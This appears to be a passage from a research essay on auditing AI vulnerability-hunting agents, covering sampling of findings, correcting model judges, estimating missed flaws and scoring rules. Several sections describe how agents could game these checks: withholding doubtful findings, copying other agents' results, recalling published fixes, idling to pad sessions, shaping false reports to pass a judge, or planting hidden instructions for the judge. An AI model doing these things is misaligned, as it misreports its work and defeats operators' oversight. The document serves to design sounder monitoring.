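Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on agents that search for vulnerabilities. The closest is *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models to judge whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable. The code stayed the same, but one version of the prompt warned that missing a vulnerability could lead to a security breach, and another said that recognising safe code avoids delays. All eight models flagged more code after the warning. In the C and C++ samples, they caught 25 percentage points more of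 the vulnerable code on average, but also flagged 26 points more of the safe code, so the warning did not make them better at telling the two apart.

Precision hardly moved, so a monitor that tracked only the confirmation rate would have missed this change. Compared with a neutral prompt, the reassuring prompt made the models flag less, which accounted for nearly all of the difference, while the warning had little effect. That is a good reason to include a group with no stated measure. But these models gave one verdict on each short piece of code, and nobody offered them points, so the results may not carry over to agents that search for hours.

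Li and colleagues tested agents on long tasks in 40 scenarios, in fields such as healthcare and finance, but none involved searching for vulnerabilities. Each scenario had two versions with the same files and tools but different wording. One ordered the agent to reach a target, and the other only described what depended on it. Across 12 models and 473 complete pairs, AI judges found serious violations under both wordings in 109 pairs, under neither in 284, only under the order in 50, and only under the softer wording in 30. The wording therefore seems to matter, but not always in the expected direction, and chance may explain some of the 80 differences. Both versions included a target, so the comparison can't show how the agents would have behaved without one.

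Even the proposed experiment would not detect a gaming habit that a model learned in training. To detect one, researchers would have to train two copies of a model with different rewards, as Helff and colleagues did with logic puzzles.

### When the monitor's measures become targets

Once an operator chooses agents by their confirmation rate, the easiest way for an agent to raise its rate is to report fewer findings. *PROBE* (2026) tested coding agents as bug finders on 20 code repositories. With a basic prompt, they reported fewer than 100 findings in total and had strong precision, but they found less than 1% of the known bugs. An operator who looked only at precision would not have seen how many bugs they missed.

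Galea Curmi and Wilde measured how many real findings models discard when they review their own reports before submitting them. Of 1,232 rejected reports that the researchers examined, 680 were real, but the models had often kept another report of the same flaw. With duplicates removed, the models lost 455 distinct findings and kept 3,979 confirmed ones. They weren't scored in a way that rewarded strictness, so an agent judged on its confirmation rate might discard more.

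The other measures have similar weaknesses. An agent can avoid severity downgrades by rating every finding minor, and can raise the number of distinct causes per report by leaving out anything that resembles an earlier finding. An operator can keep withdrawals low by never admitting a mistake. Choosing trivial bugs that a maintainer can fix in five minutes will raise the share of reports fixed, whatever their age.

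Using several measures together helps, because many of these tricks improve one measure but worsen another. Withholding doubtful findings raises the confirmation rate but tends to lower the number of confirmed findings per session. Seeking out easy bugs is harder to detect this way, because it can improve both. The operator should therefore keep some measures and targets out of training and prompt selection. Cloudflare tests each new prompt on a held-back repository to see whether the agents cover more of the code. This protection weakens if the operator keeps choosing prompts by their results on the same repository, so the held-back targets need replacing from time to time.

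## How many findings must be checked when people cannot check them all?

Most of a monitor's measures depend on people checking findings. At half an hour each, checking 1,000 findings takes 500 hours. If an operator only wants to know what share are real, checking a few dozen chosen at random gives a fair estimate.

### A random sample of 60

Suppose an agent files 1,000 reports. The operator draws 60 at random, and reviewers confirm 45 of them, or 75%. The best estimate is that 750 of the 1,000 are real, but a different draw would have given a slightly different answer. The Wilson interval allows for this. For a sample of n reports with a confirmed share p, its two ends are

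(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, and the interval will contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 such samples. Here it runs from 63% to 84%, so between about 630 and 840 of the reports are probably real. That is narrow enough to refute a claim that nearly all the reports are real, but too wide to distinguish an agent whose reports are 70% real from one whose reports are 80% real.

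Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many checks. A margin of five points either way would require checking about 225 of the 1,000 reports, or about 280 if there were 10,000, so the number of reports hardly affects the sample size needed once it is much larger than the sample. For the 31,590 candidates on Anthropic's November dashboard that no outside firm had reviewed, checking a random sample of 300 would have been enough to estimate the confirmation rate to within six points.

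### Checking only the best reports

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that looked for ordinary bugs in 100 Python packages and filed 984 reports. A model scored the reports, and two of the researchers checked 50 drawn at random from the top 80% and judged 56% valid. They then improved the scoring rules and checked all 21 reports that got full marks, of which 18 (86%) were valid.

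Applying the 86% to every report would give about 840 valid bugs, and applying the 56% would give about 550. Even 550 may be too high, because the sample excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of reports. Maaz and colleagues used the 56% to calculate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, which they call an upper bound on the real-world cost. If none of the bottom fifth were valid, the cost would be about $12.40. The 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard also comes from an unrepresentative sample, because reviewers started with findings that looked serious.

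The interval also doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. The two researchers often disagreed at first, with a kappa of 0.31 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). They settled their differences by discussion.

### Sampling by severity or by agent

A simple random sample may contain very few of the reports that matter most. If the agent rated 100 of its 1,000 reports as high severity, a sample of 60 will include about six of them. If five of those six are real, the interval for the share of high-severity reports that are real runs from 44% to 97%.

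The operator can instead draw 30 reports from the high-severity group and 30 from the rest. If reviewers confirm 27 of the first 30, the interval for high-severity reports narrows to between 74% and 97%. If they confirm 21 of the other 30, the estimate for the whole set is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%

Combining the two samples would give 48 out of 60, or 80%, which is too high because half the sample came from a tenth of the reports. This design also makes the overall estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 15 points instead of 11, because only 30 checks cover 900 reports. An operator who mainly wants the total should sample each group in proportion to its size.

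Sampling by agent works the same way, but the agents need to have searched the same targets. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes security agents at the Ethereum Foundation. Almost none of their candidate findings survived checking on mature, heavily audited code, while more survived on less explored code.

Sampling by group can still miss problems in small groups. The software company Elastic built an AI agent to triage reports from its bug bounty programme. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* reports that a sample of 300 reports, drawn by group, seemed good enough to guide improvements. Running the agent on all of the roughly 3,300 past reports showed that it accepted too many false reports of injection attacks and rejected too many real reports of cross-site scripting.

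### When the sample contains no false reports

Even if all 60 sampled reports are real, some of the other 940 may be false. If a share f of all the reports is false, the chance of drawing n real ones in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. For n = 60, f is about 5%, so at 95% confidence, up to about 50 of the 1,000 reports could still be false.

To show that fewer than 1% of findings are false, people would have to check about 300 and find no false ones. All 112 Firefox bugs that Carlini and colleagues reported turned out to be real, but if we treat them as a random sample of such reports, the false share could still be as high as 2.7%.

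### Correcting a model judge

A model can judge every report much more cheaply than people can. Elastic puts the model's cost at about $2 for a typical report, compared with 30 to 60 minutes of a senior engineer's time. But a model judge accepts some false reports and rejects some real ones, so the share it accepts isn't the share that are real.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real reports that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of false reports that it rejects. If a share θ of the reports is real, the judge accepts a share

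A = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first part is real reports that it rightly accepts, and the second is false ones that get through. Solving for θ gives

θ = (A + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. With a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 70% and an acceptance rate of 80%, θ is 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. For 1,000 reports, the numbers are:

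| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 731 | 69 | 800 |
| Judge rejects | 38 | 162 | 200 |
| Total | 769 | 231 | 1,000 |

The operator still needs people to measure the judge's two error rates, and those measurements add uncertainty to the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting margin of error. If the only human checks are the 60 in the example, with 45 real reports and 15 false ones, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 12 points. The human checks alone would give a margin of 11 points, so using the judge does not make the estimate more precise.

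The correction is more useful when the operator can reuse old checks. If people had measured the judge on 600 earlier reports with the same mix, the margin for a new batch of 1,000 would be about five points without any new human work. This assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made that assumption when it tested a judge on 164 pairs of comments from scientific reviews and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, and it lists the assumption as a limitation.

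The formula also fails at the extremes. If the judge in the example accepted all 1,000 reports, θ would be 108%, so the judge's real specificity on this batch must be below 70%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case in which a judge reported no failures by AI agents that handle transactions. Without independent human checks, that result put no limit on the true failure rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

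Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a more general way to combine a few human checks with many model verdicts. For a share of real reports, the estimate is

judge's rate on all reports + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the 1,000 reports and 47 of the 60 in the sample, or 78.3%. People confirm 45 of the 60, or 75%. The judge's rate is 3.3 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the whole set is 80% minus 3.3 points, or 76.7%.

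If the judge and the reviewers disagree about only six of the 60 reports, the margin is about eight points, and the 60 human checks give about the same precision as 100 would without the judge. The precision improves because the human checks are used to estimate only the difference between human and model verdicts, which varies less than the verdicts themselves. The same approach works for other quantities, such as an average severity score, and requires no assumptions about how the judge works.

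A poor judge can make the original method less precise than using the human checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight λ, chosen from the data:

human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all reports − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human checks needed. These reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas if the judge's verdicts carry no information.

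Both versions need a sample drawn from the same kind of reports as the rest. Lee and colleagues point out that an old sample can bias both versions if the mix of real and false reports has changed, while Rogan and Gladen's correction still works after such a change if the judge's two error rates have stayed the same. For an audit of a security agent, drawing a new sample from each batch seems safer than assuming that either the mix or the error rates haven't changed.

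### How accurate are model judges?

Elastic reports that its agent agreed with people on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. That figure doesn't separate invalid reports the agent accepted from valid ones it rejected. On the 300-report sample, five rounds of improvement raised the agent's precision from 52% to 68%, so people had still rejected about a third of the reports it accepted. Elastic wrote new rules after studying mistakes on that same sample, so the 68% is probably higher than it would be on new reports. A person still makes the final decision on every report.

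A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be poor at telling valid reports from invalid ones. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,942 published reports from HackerOne, of which companies had accepted 86%. GPT-5 judged 82% of the test reports correctly, less than it would have scored by accepting everything. It accepted 91% of the valid reports but rejected only 28% of the invalid ones. A judge with those error rates would accept 78% of a batch in which 30% of reports were valid and 89% of a batch in which 90% were, so its acceptance rate is a poor measure of how many reports are valid.

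Newer models have done better on narrower questions. *CheckerBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5's verdicts with the majority verdict of three people on 200 warnings from static analysis, which examines code without running it. The model accepted 144 of the 149 warnings the majority judged real (97%) and rejected 44 of the 51 it judged false (86%). It may be easier to judge whether a warning is correct than whether a company will consider a report in scope, a common source of error in Zheng and colleagues' test.

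Ethiack, a security company, tested its judge on 25 true and 25 false findings. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) report that the chosen model made about one mistake on average, marking a true finding as a duplicate. This too is a company's own result, and with only 25 false findings tested, the rule of three means the judge could still accept up to about 12% of false ones. Ethiack also picked the model because it did best on these same 50 findings, and gave it a list of known vulnerabilities to compare them with, which nobody has when searching for unknown ones. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports similar accuracy, 48 out of 50, for a judge that also compared findings with known flaws.

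Rejecting a real flaw can do more harm than accepting a false one, but accuracy scores treat the two errors alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of filtering 200 warnings about Android drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. Methods that let GPT-5.5 decide which warnings to drop discarded 11 to 18 of the 40. In the paper's alternative, the model only prepares a small test program, and the system drops a warning only if a mathematical analysis rules out the error. This method discarded 64% of the false alarms and none of the 40 bugs, yet its overall accuracy was two to 5.5 points lower. It also recovered a bug that human reviewers had missed, a reminder that the human verdicts in all these tests contain errors too.

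Adding more judges may not help much. HackerOne tested three models on 38 cases of vulnerable or repaired code. *GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Sonnet 4.6* (Prins, Wijpkema and Mazlumoglu) reports that all three exceeded 80% accuracy with a generic set-up and better prompts and tools raised this to 98%. These are again the company's own figures. Two or more models shared 75% of the errors, so a majority vote barely improved the result.

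### Reports shaped to pass

People usually measure a judge's specificity on honest mistakes, but an agent rewarded in training for accepted reports may produce a different kind of false report, one the judge tends to accept.

In the example, the judge rejected 70% of false reports. Suppose further training teaches the agent to write false reports that the judge rejects only 10% of the time, and the share of reports that are real falls from 77% to 30%. The judge will then accept 0.95 × 30% + 0.90 × 70%, or 91.5%, of all reports. An operator who still corrects for the old error rates will conclude that the real share has risen to 95%, even though it has fallen to 30%.

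A judge's error rates can shift even when nobody is trying to fool it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. Applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. The correction for judge errors divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so using the wrong error rates distorts the estimate more when that number is small. For one judge, it was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's.

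A report's wording can also influence the judge. Elastic found that in over 30% of analyses, early versions of its agent adopted the report's language without checking it. In *Narratives Mislead* (2026), models overrated the severity of at least 45% of bug bounty reports, whatever the prompt. When the prompt included examples, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. A report can contain hidden instructions to the judge, which Elastic considers the most likely attack on its system.

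None of these tests used an agent trained to get past the judge, so it is unknown how such training would affect a judge of vulnerability reports. The safest response is to have people check a random sample from every new batch and compare their verdicts with the judge's. They should run the proofs themselves, because polished writing can mislead people too. They also shouldn't know which agent filed a report, because Zheng and colleagues found that reporters with good reputations got more favourable decisions than others on nearly identical reports.

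### Making false reports unprofitable

Audits can also discourage false reports, if the results count towards the score that trains or selects the agent. Suppose each accepted report earns r points and reviewers audit a random share q of them. A false report earns r if nobody audits it and loses L points if somebody does. On average it earns

(1 − q)r − qL

Filing false reports therefore lowers an agent's expected score when qL is greater than (1 − q)r. With an audit rate of 5% and one point per report, the penalty has to exceed 0.95/0.05 = 19 points, because reviewers miss an average of 19 false reports for each one they catch, and the penalty has to outweigh the points from all 19. The penalty has to exceed four points at an audit rate of 20%, and 99 points at 1%.

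Reviewers also have to recognise false reports when they audit them. If they catch only 70%, the penalty at a 5% audit rate has to be about 28. The agent must not be able to predict which reports will be audited, so the operator should draw the sample after the agent has filed everything.

A much larger penalty isn't always better, because it also punishes honest mistakes. With a penalty of 100 and a 5% audit rate, the agent loses about four points on average for each false report. An agent that wants the highest score would withhold any report it considers less than 80% likely to be real, including some reports of real vulnerabilities. If the training software caps penalties at the size of the reward, however, audits deter false reports only when reviewers check more than half of them.

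Luck matters more when the operator uses the score to choose between agents. If each report has a 5% chance of being audited, an agent that files 20 false reports has a 36% chance that none of them will be checked. Among many candidates, the top scorer may well be one that padded its count and escaped detection, so the operator should audit the leading candidates again before choosing.

The condition doesn't apply to an agent that only reads about the penalty in its prompt. Catching a false report doesn't change the model, and the next session may start with no record of it. The agent also may not be trying to maximise points, or may not know that a report is false. For such an agent, the penalty is one more instruction, and the operator has to measure its effect. Kouremetis and colleagues tried a strict warning, but it also listed the forbidden actions, so it can't show what a threat achieves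 alone.

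## How can anyone tell what the agent missed?

Checking an agent's reports, however carefully, reveals nothing about the vulnerabilities it didn't report. Suppose a program contains 100 vulnerabilities, ten of them serious. An agent reports 40, and reviewers confirm all 40, but every one is minor. The count is accurate and the confirmation rate is 100%, but the agent's recall is 40% overall and zero for serious vulnerabilities.

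No one has a complete list of the flaws in real software, so we can't tell from the 99 reports in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot how many flaws the six projects still contain. But an operator can estimate recall, the share of flaws the agent finds, by planting flaws in the code, testing the agent on flaws people found in the past, or comparing independent searches.

### Planted flaws

Microsoft tested MDASH, the multi-agent system behind its CyberGym score, on a sample device driver that it uses in job interviews for security researchers. The driver contains 21 deliberate vulnerabilities, and MDASH found all of them with no false alarms. Microsoft has never published the driver, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The result comes from a single run. Even if the 21 vulnerabilities were a random sample of the flaws in such drivers, the Wilson interval for recall would be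 85% to 100%.

In 1970, the programmer Gerald Weinberg described planting bugs as a way to train and motivate programmers. Mills turned it into a method for estimating how many bugs a tester missed, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). If a tester finds 15 of 20 planted bugs, recall on those is 75%. If the tester also finds 30 natural bugs, and natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, those 30 should be 75% of the natural bugs, which makes 40 in all and ten undiscovered.

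But planted bugs are often easier to find than natural ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time in total. The fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in the 16 main test programs. The same programs contained at least 50 previously reported natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

Part of that gap came from the set-up, because most of the natural bugs needed a sanitizer to show up, and 17 of them needed command-line options that the tests didn't use. Location also mattered. In three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers usually reached within an hour. The planting tool could only insert bugs along a path it could already reach.

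Tricks suited to planted bugs can also raise the score. Many of these bugs were triggered by one particular number in the input. When Bundt and colleagues gave the fuzzer AFL a list of constants taken from the program, the number of planted bugs it found rose from 15 to 655 out of 861.

An AI agent reads code, so a flaw's distance from well-tested paths may matter less to it than to a fuzzer. But it can also notice clues that a flaw was planted, such as machine-generated variable names or a calculation that serves no purpose, which a fuzzer would ignore. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* (Aggarwal and Singh), from the security company HackerOne, describes a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. AI systems in the contest found 86% of the planted flaws in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, but nobody knows how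 many more of these there were, so the share they found is unknown.

*MobileCybench* (2026) uses 24 natural flaws in mobile apps instead of planted ones. The researchers had reported 23 of these themselves, and none was public before that. At least one of the tested agents found 19 of the 24. Such a list is more realistic, but it can't include flaws that the researchers also missed.

### Past flaws

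Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. MDASH found 27 of 28 confirmed flaws (96%) in clfs.sys, which handles logs, and all seven in tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic. With so few cases, the confidence intervals are wide: 82–99% for clfs.sys and 65–100% for tcpip.sys. Microsoft warns that these results don't predict what share of future flaws MDASH will find.

The main risk in a test like this is that the system already contains information about the flaws it is tested on. Windows source code is private, but public CVE records describe many of its past flaws. Microsoft also built MDASH's agents from research into past CVE records and their patches. If that research covered any of the 35 test cases, the agents had an advantage they won't have with new flaws. Microsoft also attributes part of the 96% to a plugin it wrote for clfs.sys, so the result may not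 carry over to components without such a plugin.

Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of old Firefox vulnerabilities, but Anthropic was concerned that some of them may have been in its training data. Anthropic therefore had the model search the current version of Firefox, where it found 22 new vulnerabilities. The model could not have memorised these, but Anthropic could not calculate recall without a list of the vulnerabilities in that version.

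Even without any leak, past flaws are a biased sample because someone managed to find them. The agent's recall on them is probably higher than its recall on flaws nobody has found.

A list of known flaws helps show where a system loses them. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* examines the 52 CyberGym tasks that a later version of MDASH failed. In eight, the search missed the intended flaw. In ten, the system found it but its validator rejected it as false, and in 34 it couldn't produce a working proof. The system therefore lost far more known flaws to strict checking than to poor searching. These proportions would probably differ in a real search, because CyberGym gives the agent a description of the flaw.

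### Overlap between independent searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software testers have used this method, called capture–recapture, since the 1970s. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) suggested applying it to vulnerabilities by having three or more independent teams test the same target.

Suppose one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws appear in both. The second search has found a share m/n₁ of the first search's flaws. If the searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find, it should have found about the same share of all N flaws in the program:

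n₂/N = m/n₁, so N = n₁n₂/m

If the first search finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 12 in common, the second has found 12 of the first search's 40, or 30%. Its own 30 flaws should then be about 30% of all the flaws, so the total is about 100. Together the searches have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, so neither search has found about 42.

This formula tends to run high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's version corrects for both:

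N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31/13 − 1 ≈ 97

The standard error is about 16, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 65 to 129. Even if every assumption holds, the two searches may have missed anywhere from 7 to 71 flaws.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the program also contains 100 flaws of a kind that neither agent can recognise. These flaws won't change the results of either search, so the estimate will stay near 100 when the true total is 200. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly warns that a fuzzer's results can only support estimates about flaws the fuzzer can find.

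The study by Galea Curmi and Wilde shows how large this error can be. They ran each of their 24 combinations twice, and a single run found, on average, 68–91% of what the same model found in two runs. If the runs were equal in size, the formula would imply that two runs of one model had found 78–99% of all the flaws. But the whole study confirmed 265 distinct security flaws, and no combination's two runs found more than 60.4% of them. True recall is even lower if there are flaws that all 24 combinations missed.

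Running more searches helps, as does using different models, since 14.3% of the 265 flaws were found by only one model. Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on eight documents with known defects, which professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best method had a typical error of 5–16%. Briand and colleagues recommend a "jackknife" method, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others and relies heavily on how many defects only one inspector found.

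False findings raise the estimate. If each search in the example adds ten false findings and none of them match, the totals become 50 and 40 with the same 12 in common, and the simple formula gives 167 instead of 100. Missed duplicates also raise the estimate. If there are no false findings but the triager fails to recognise four of the 12 shared flaws because the two agents described them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

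Dividing the work also raises the estimate of what the agents missed. If an operator sends one agent to the image code and another to the network code, their findings will have almost nothing in common, however thorough they are. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in counting links between mathematical results. Researchers searched for citations by label and by name, but authors generally used one or the other, so the small overlap exaggerated the number of missing links.

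*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture–recapture for fuzzing because it is unclear when two crashes come from the same flaw and because the searches aren't independent. That seems too strict for agents. If people have confirmed the findings and merged duplicates, and both agents searched the whole target, the remaining errors mostly lower the estimate, so it can serve as a rough minimum.

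A related method runs successive searches, removing the flaws found in each before the next begins. If every search finds the same share of the remaining flaws, the total is n₁²/(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found in the first and second searches. In Aggarwal and Singh's example, one team finds 80 flaws and the next finds 60, which implies a total of 320. Adding ten false findings to the second search would double the estimate to 640. They also argue that AI has shown vulnerabilities to be plentiful, but their calculation uses a hypothetical AI search, with 800 findings and then 720.

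### Why three scanners agreed on only 5% of findings

*AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, August 2026) reports on a comparison of three AI scanners, which Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes in detail. On the same 50,000-line Java application, a simple scan with Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 36 findings, a multi-agent scan with the same model returned eight, and Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, returned 19. Of the 59 distinct findings, all three scanners reported three, and 42 came from only one scanner.

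Contrast, which sells tools that monitor running applications, treats the low agreement as a sign that each scanner misses many real flaws. That would follow if all 59 findings were real, but Contrast's staff checked the high- and critical-severity ones and found that a meaningful portion were false. False findings from different scanners rarely match, so they reduce agreement even when no scanner has missed anything. One scanner also returned only eight findings, so all three could have agreed on at most 14% of the 59.

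The two stronger scanners, Claude Security and the multi-agent scan, agreed much more. Both found the two clearest real vulnerabilities, which the simple scan missed. With the three findings common to all the scanners, they shared at least five of the multi-agent scan's eight. Chapman's formula then estimates a total of 29 vulnerabilities or fewer. If the simple scan and Claude Security shared only the three common findings, the formula gives 184. Neither estimate is reliable, because many of the findings were unverified and all three scanners used Anthropic's models. Contrast's figures are also inconsistent, since the scanners' separate totals come to 63 reports but the stated overlaps imply 79.

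Much of the disagreement may also be due to chance. When Contrast ran the simple scan three times on the same code, only 17% of the distinct findings appeared every time. For a scan with Claude Opus, the figure was 25%.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) suggests that this instability mostly affects doubtful findings. It ran each model five times and compared the results with those of Snyk's conventional code scanner. Of the findings that matched the scanner's, 84.8% appeared in all five runs, compared with 13.7% of the others. The unmatched findings aren't necessarily false, and the matched ones may be easy flaws that any model would find again. Still, the 5% figure is weak evidence about recall, because it mixes missed flaws with false alarms and random variation.

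### Evidence that needs no list

If repeated runs keep finding new flaws, the earlier runs were incomplete. Cloudflare, whose single runs found only about half of the bugs, watches for this instead of estimating recall. In *The History Is the Detector*, ten identical scans with GPT-5 mini each reported 125–147 findings, and together they reported 243 distinct ones. A second run added 32 new findings on average, and a third added 18. Of the 243 findings, 55 appeared in only one run each. A simple jackknife estimate adds nine-tenths of those 55 to the 243, giving an estimated total of about 293, including findings that all ten runs missed.

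That estimates what the same agent would report if it kept running, including its false findings. An agent that stops reporting new findings may have run out of approaches to try while many flaws remain. A high repeat rate can also mislead. Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* compares two agents that use the same model. One found 75% of its true findings in all three runs, while the other repeated far fewer. On one target, combining the runs added many real flaws to the second agent's results with no loss of precision, but mainly added false findings to the first's.

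Unexamined code is another sign of missed flaws. Cloudflare divides each repository into cells, one for every combination of a code area and a type of attack, and sends agents to cells that have had little attention. The security company Trail of Bits has a tool that tracks which code an agent has read. An unexamined area is a good reason to doubt a claim that the software is clean, but flaws may remain even in code that was examined. In Bundt and colleagues' tests, fuzzers reached all but 13 of the 1,831 blocks of code involved in four natural bugs and still found none of the bugs. *The History Is the Detector* reports that in 97.6% of the cases where one run lacked a finding that another had reported, the reason was that the agent had examined the code and judged it safe.

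Cloudflare suspects a crash when a session finds nothing or ends very fast without follow-up tasks. But short sessions aren't always poor ones. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that Codex and MiniMax were by far the fastest and detected about as much as Gemini, while the Qwen models were the slowest and detected the least. An operator should therefore compare a session's length with that of other sessions by the same agent on similar targets. Longer sessions can also add false findings, which piled up in the second half of each session when Ethiack tested Claude Code on one target.

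### Which of these could an agent inflate?

An agent could improve almost any of these measures without finding another flaw. In the capture–recapture example, suppose the second agent can read the first agent's notes and copies 18 findings it had missed. The second agent's total rises to 48 and the overlap to 30, so the estimate falls from 100 flaws to 64. Together the agents have still found only 58 distinct flaws, but that now appears to be 91% of the total instead of 58%.

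| Evidence | How an agent could inflate it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Look for code that seems out of place, or compare the target with a public copy | Use private code and imitate its style |
| Past flaws | Recall or look up the published fix | Use flaws disclosed after the model's training, and block web access |
| Overlap between searches | Copy another agent's findings | Keep the agents' notes separate |
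| Few new flaws on repeated runs | Report the same easy flaws each time | Repeat the search with a different model |
| Code examined | Open every file without analysing it | Plant flaws in areas the agent marks as examined |
| Session length | Wait, or repeat useless commands | Review what the agent did with the time |

In tests, agents have already looked up or recalled published fixes. The other tricks are possibilities, and the same patterns can appear without any intent to inflate the count. For example, an agent may open a file and fail to understand it, or copy a finding because the operator asked for a complete report.

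A private set of natural flaws is probably the hardest of these to game, since the agent can't look up the answers and the flaws show no signs of having been planted. Building the set takes a lot of work, because somebody has to find the flaws first and then leave them unfixed in the test copy. Once a flaw becomes public, it can enter the training data of later models, so the operator has to keep finding replacements.

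## What should a security agent be asked to achieve instead?

An agent can inflate any of these measures once something depends on it, so an operator needs a target that does little harm even when the agent pursues it too hard. The smallest change to a count of confirmed findings is to deduct points for rejected ones.

### Deducting points for rejected findings

Suppose a confirmed finding earns v points and a rejected one costs c. If the agent thinks a candidate has a chance p of being real, reporting it earns on average

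pv − (1 − p)c

Keeping quiet earns nothing, so reporting pays only if

p > c/(v + c)

With v = 1 and c = 0.5, the agent should report a candidate only if it is more than one-third likely to be real. If c is zero, as in a plain count of confirmed findings, the agent should report everything. In the ten-hour example, the half-point deduction moves the deep plan ahead of the shallow plan, with a score of 0.8 against −17.5.

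As with audit penalties, a higher c makes reports more reliable but also makes the agent withhold doubtful flaws that could be serious. At c = 9, the agent has to be 90% sure to report a flaw. Even at c = 0.5, it would withhold a suspected way to take over a server if it estimated a 30% chance that it was real. Reviewing 100 such suspicions at half an hour each would take 50 hours and reveal about 30 ways to take over a server, which most operators would consider time well spent.

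The operator can avoid this by tying the points to what a flaw is worth. If a real flaw is worth V and reviewing any report costs k, a review is worthwhile when the probability p that the flaw is real is above k/V. The agent will apply the same threshold if the reward is v = V − k and the deduction is c = k. For example, v = 1 and c = 0.5 suit a flaw worth three times the cost of its review. For a flaw worth 100 times that cost, the deduction stays at 0.5, the reward rises to 49.5, and the agent should report anything with more than a 1% chance of being real.

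Findings need to be weighted by severity, and reviewers, not the agent, have to set the severity. In September 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner found a curl flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading data to it. Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, but it adds no more to a plain count than a minor flaw does.

An operator could also let the agent label a report as a suspicion, with fewer points at stake. Suppose a suspicion earns 0.3 points if the vulnerability is real and loses 0.05 if it isn't, while a full report still earns 1 or loses 0.5. The agent then does best to report nothing if the vulnerability has less than a 14% chance of being real, file a suspicion between 14% and 39%, and file a full report above that. Reviewers with little time can read the full reports first.

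This assumes that the agent can judge how likely its candidates are to be real. If it gives each candidate a 40% chance but only 20% are real, it will keep reporting them and lose an average of 0.2 points per report. Training on the score would gradually correct this overconfidence, but describing the score in a prompt might not.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge kept score

The largest public trial of such a scoring system was the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025. Seven teams' systems searched and repaired open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers' scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), set these points for each target:

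- 2 for a proof, meaning an input that reliably crashes the program
- 6 for a patch that removes a flaw and passes the project's functionality tests
- 1 for correctly judging whether a supplied warning was true
- up to 7 for correctly linking a proof, a patch and a warning about the same flaw, with the same amount deducted if any link was wrong

Points for the first three fell to half their value by the deadline. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the weights reflect the benefit to developers, since a patch removes a problem that a proof only demonstrates.

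The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each target by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost about 0.01% of its points, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 25% lost 32%.

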